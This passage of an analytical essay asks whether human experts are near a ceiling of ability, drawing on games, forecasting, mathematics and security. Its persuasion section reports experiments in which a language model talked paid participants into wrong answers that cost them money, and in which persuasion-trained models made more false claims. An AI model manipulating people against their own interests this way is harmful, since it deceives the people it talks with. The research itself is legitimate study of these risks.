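In slides about the paper, Narayanan divides the limits on human ability into three kinds and gives an example of each:

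- Computational limits, as in chess. People can't calculate fast enough.
- Intrinsic limits, as in writing. The task itself leaves little room to do better.
- Knowledge limits, as in medical research. Nobody has the facts yet.

More computing power helps most with tasks like chess, and Narayanan thinks most tasks aren't like chess. Narayanan and Kapoor expect forecasting to have a large "irreducible error", which comes from chance and can't be removed by any forecaster. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

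They also say that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who use it. This is true even in chess, since anyone can copy a program's moves. But they admit that a person working with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the human contributes, which is what matters for the claim that human experts are near the ceiling.

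They also argue that companies and institutions adopt new technology slowly. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to them, agrees with much of this but objects that they use it to understate AI's impact. Either way, slow adoption is not evidence of a ceiling on ability, because a hospital may take ten years to adopt a program that was already better than its doctors.

### The case for a ceiling far above us

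In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" (quoted in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*). He explains that we filled this role because we got there first. Our ancestors' intelligence rose over millions of years, and civilisation began soon after they became intelligent enough for it. Only about 400 generations have passed since the first farmers, too few for evolution to have made us much more intelligent. So we should expect to be just above the level that civilisation requires, wherever the ceiling is. As in Chalmers's argument from evolution, a ceiling close to that level would be a coincidence.

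Yudkowsky also cites brain size as evidence. A human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and uses a fifth of the body's energy. Natural selection tends to direct energy to where it most improves survival and reproduction. When our ancestors evolved better ways of thinking, their brains could have shrunk, done the same work and left more energy for the immune system. Instead they grew, which suggests that better ways of thinking made additional neurons more valuable.

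This is evidence against sharply diminishing returns up to the human level, but it measures the value of intelligence by the number of offspring. If our ancestors used their intelligence mainly to outwit one another, even a slight advantage could have been worth a lot of energy. Brains might then have kept growing even if the extra neurons added little to anyone's ability to understand the world.

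Yudkowsky's other evidence is how badly people do at some simple tasks. Most of us can't multiply two three-digit numbers in our heads. In another task, people see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people have to say which cards they would turn over to test the rule that a vowel always has an even number on the back. Usually only about one person in ten gives the right answer, A and 7. Yudkowsky says there is no known reason for intelligence to become much harder to build just above the human level.

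Some of these failings may be less serious than they look. Hutter points out that behaviour people once called irrational has often turned out to be rational for a different goal.

In a text for Edge, Bostrom adds that human brainpower is not a constant of nature like the speed of light, and that machines could in principle process information more efficiently than brains. Machines are also free of the brain's limits on size, energy and signal speed. These arguments make a general ceiling at human level very unlikely, but they don't show how much better than human experts a machine could be at a particular job.

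### Returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes a middle position in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much a little more intelligence adds when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Similarly, a more intelligent scientist may have to wait for cells to grow, for someone to collect the data, or for a regulator's approval. Some systems are also too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.

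Amodei expects the returns to intelligence in biology to be high but limited. He thinks AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years. He also expects the returns to grow with time, because intelligent machines will find ways around some obstacles, for example through better experiments.

Other inputs can limit the returns to better reasoning. Suppose doctors misdiagnose 10 patients in every 100, six because of faulty reasoning and four because no available test would have shown the disease. A perfect reasoner would still misdiagnose those four. It would make 60 percent fewer errors than the doctors, but its accuracy would be only 96 percent, compared with their 90. The doctors therefore seem near the ceiling if performance is measured by accuracy, but far from it if measured by errors.

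### Chess, Go and checkers

Games give the clearest evidence because their rules are fixed and anyone can count the wins.

| Game | Result of perfect play | Lead of the best programs over the best people |
|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | A draw | None |
| Checkers | A draw, as Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved in 2007 | Small |
| Chess | Almost certainly a draw, though nobody has proved it | About 750 rating points |
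| Go | Unknown | About two or three stones |

In checkers, the best human player, Marion Tinsley, was close to perfect. He lost fewer than ten tournament and match games in about 45 years, two of them to Schaeffer's program Chinook. A perfect player could have done little better against the same opponents.

In chess, the best programs have ratings of about 3,630, while the highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The two ratings aren't strictly comparable, because programs and people rarely play each other in rated games. Taken at face value, the gap of about 750 points means that a champion would score about one point in 76 games, for example with two draws and 74 losses. One program has beaten grandmasters in fast games despite starting without a knight.

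The best chess programs may also be near the ceiling. When DeepMind's AlphaZero played itself, 88 percent of games were draws at one second per move and 98 percent at one minute. If the best program drew 95 of 100 games against a perfect player and lost five, the perfect player's rating would be only about 17 points higher. A program that plays itself may miss the same mistakes on both sides, so these draws don't prove that it is close to perfect. But games between different top programs also end in draws so often that organisers start them from unbalanced positions.

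Human experts were therefore near the ceiling in checkers and far below it in chess, and today's chess programs are probably close to it.

In Go, a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board. In 2018 the program Fine Art gave two stones to Ke Jie, one of the strongest players in the world, and still won. Professionals used to guess that a perfect player could give them three or four. Go players have about 40 ranks between a beginner and a champion, each worth roughly one stone, so the programs' lead is less than a tenth of the human range, though it is enough to win almost every game played without extra stones.

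The history of Go also shows that a long plateau in human skill need not be a ceiling. Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a strong program to evaluate 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves hardly changed until AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and then it rose. Players had been stuck for decades at a level they could exceed once they saw new ideas. As Yudkowsky stresses in his reply to Chollet, AlphaGo Zero took only three days to surpass everything people had learned about the game. It started with only the rules and went on to win all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee.

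The range of human ability is not always narrow, since chess programs needed about 30 years to rise from weak tournament play in 1967 to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997. Yudkowsky describes all humans as a tiny dot among possible minds, which suggests that AI should pass from ordinary to champion level very quickly. Go fits this description better, since DeepMind took 19 months to get from beating the European champion to beating Ke Jie.

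He also uses chess to argue that groups of people work together inefficiently. In 1999 Kasparov played a single game against thousands of people who discussed their moves in an online forum, with four young masters to advise them. Kasparov won, although his opponents had thousands of times as much brain between them. They chose each move by a vote in which most voters were weak players, so the result may be better evidence about voting than about teamwork. A small team of grandmasters might have done better.

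A program that beats every champion can still be far from perfect. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an AI to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the best Go programs, and it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, a danger KataGo failed to detect. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, learned the trick and used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a top program.

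### Forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting depends on how much of experts' error comes from chance. The usual measure of error is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a forecaster gives and what happens. On the scale Sotala uses, a perfect forecaster scores 0 and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.5.

Sotala reports the results of a large tournament that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to run from 2011. Its best participants became known as superforecasters:

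| Forecasters | Brier score | Equivalent to always giving the true outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who always says 50 percent | 0.50 | 50% |
| Other participants, first year | 0.37 | 57% |
| Superforecasters, first year | 0.25 | 65% |
| Superforecasters, second year | 0.07 | 81% |

The questions changed from year to year, so the second year's may have been easier. Most of the superforecasters had no special knowledge of the subjects, yet they also beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data. In an earlier study, Tetlock had found that experts were no better than newspaper readers at long-range political forecasts. The professionals had evidently not reached the ceiling for forecasts a few months ahead, even if nobody can do much better at forecasts many years ahead.

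It is harder to determine how much anyone could improve on the superforecasters. Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening. A forecaster who says 70 percent will score 0.42 on average, and one who says 60 percent will score 0.44. Perfect judgement would therefore improve the second forecaster's score by less than 5 percent, and the remaining 0.42 is the irreducible error that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

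However, the error is irreducible only for someone with the same information. Suppose local newspapers in a language the forecaster can't read would show that the chance is either 95 percent or 5 percent. Anyone who read them could get an average score of 0.095. An AI can read far more than any team of people, so its irreducible error may be much lower than theirs.

Direct comparisons suggest that AI is approaching the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench gives people and language models the same questions and adjusts the scores for difficulty. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. In October 2025 superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model scored 0.101. The best models had been improving by about 0.016 a year, which would bring them level with the superforecasters around the end of 2026. *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*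 (Ren and Khoja, 2025) gives a 60 percent chance that AI will meaningfully outperform most trained people by the end of November 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted only that AI would not do meaningfully better, so a tie would not refute them. Steady improvement that continued past the human level would count against them. If the models instead level off near the superforecasters' score, that would be good evidence of a ceiling, at least for questions of this kind.

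### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor object that participants in most tests of AI persuasion have little or nothing to lose by being persuaded. In one study they discuss, people only had to say whether they believed a claim or, at most, give a £20 bonus to charity, which many would do anyway.

A 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues comes a little closer to their test. The researchers paid people to answer quiz questions correctly while a chat partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person with a financial incentive to succeed, tried to influence them. When arguing for a wrong answer, Claude succeeded about 46 percent of the time and the humans about 35 percent. Participants who believed the wrong answers lost money, so Claude was better at getting them to act against their own interests. But the losses were very small, and the human persuaders were not professionals.

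Greater intelligence seems to make a model only modestly more persuasive in short political conversations. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model with ten times as much computing power raised its effect on opinions by about 1.6 percentage points. Training a model specifically to persuade could raise its effect by about half, but the most persuasive models also made more false claims.

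These results are compatible with a ceiling not far above skilled people, at least for a single conversation with a stranger. They provide little evidence about an AI that has advised someone for years and knows what they fear. An AI can also talk to many people at once. If one person in 10,000 falls for a certain fraud, a human who makes 50 calls a day will find about one victim a year. An AI that makes a million calls will find about a hundred, even if it is no more persuasive than the human.

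### Mathematics

In mathematics, AI has passed the best humans on some famous problems, and there is no sign of a plateau. In November 2026, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Earlier that year, an AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 question about when a system of polynomial equations can be reversed. According to Smith, Tao turned to AI for help understanding the solution. Genewein and colleagues list a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups, and a single OpenAI run that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts.

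The pace of AI progress has surprised people who follow it closely. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) recounts its author's January 2026 prediction that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer the author thought the prediction had clearly failed, though on a closer look the case was more ambiguous.

These proofs count against an inference Chollet made in 2017. He observed that people with very high IQs don't usually solve major outstanding problems, and took this as a sign that a superhuman brain wouldn't either. Many of the best mathematicians of the past 167 years tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and their failure turned out to be weak evidence of what a machine could do.

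Mathematics also has no equivalent of the drawn game that limits chess players. Every program leaves some true statements unproved, so a better mathematician is always possible in principle. Many of those statements may interest no one, and Smith thinks we will still need people to decide which mathematics we want and why.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that mathematics is another field like chess, because it needs no new facts about the world and a computer can check the answers. That is fair, but it makes their exceptions much more important. Physics, engineering and computer security all depend on mathematics or programming, so a large lead in either would matter well beyond that field.

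### What success in one field says about others

Inferring a general level of intelligence from any of these results is risky. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that excellent performance on one type of task doesn't justify assuming broad ability, and that failure on an obvious task doesn't show a lack of outstanding general intelligence. KataGo's failure to recognize rings of stones fits this argument. The Riemann proof and a bad restaurant recommendation are therefore both weak evidence about whether AI can run a company.

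The evidence also comes mostly from fields with quick, reliable tests, where self-improvement works best, so AI may make less progress in other fields than this evidence suggests.

Human experts, too, often perform badly in fields with poor feedback. Sotala reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau, in which weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters perform well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts perform badly. Intelligence analysts seldom find out whether they were right, and each case differs from the last. If their main difficulty is missing feedback, an AI that learned from a million past cases with known outcomes could do much better than they do. If their main difficulty is chance, the AI would soon reach the same ceiling. Experts' poor results fit both explanations, so we can't tell from them which is right.

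A machine doesn't always need a large lead to win. Hutter suggested that a tiny advantage might decide who holds power among agents close to the ceiling. Financial markets offer an example. Robert Mercer, who helped run the investment firm Renaissance Technologies, reportedly said that the firm was right on 50.75 percent of its trades. If those trades were independent even-money bets of equal size, the chance of an overall loss after 100,000 trades would be about one in a million. The firm's main fund earned about 66 percent a year before fees for three decades.

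In computer security, a few missed errors can matter even more. Programmers have been checking the code of Linux, the operating system behind most of the internet, since 1991. Genewein and colleagues report that an AI working on its own has since found nearly a thousand flaws in the system's core that would let an ordinary user take control of a machine. Even if a defender finds 990 of a thousand such flaws, an attacker can still take control by finding one of the other ten.
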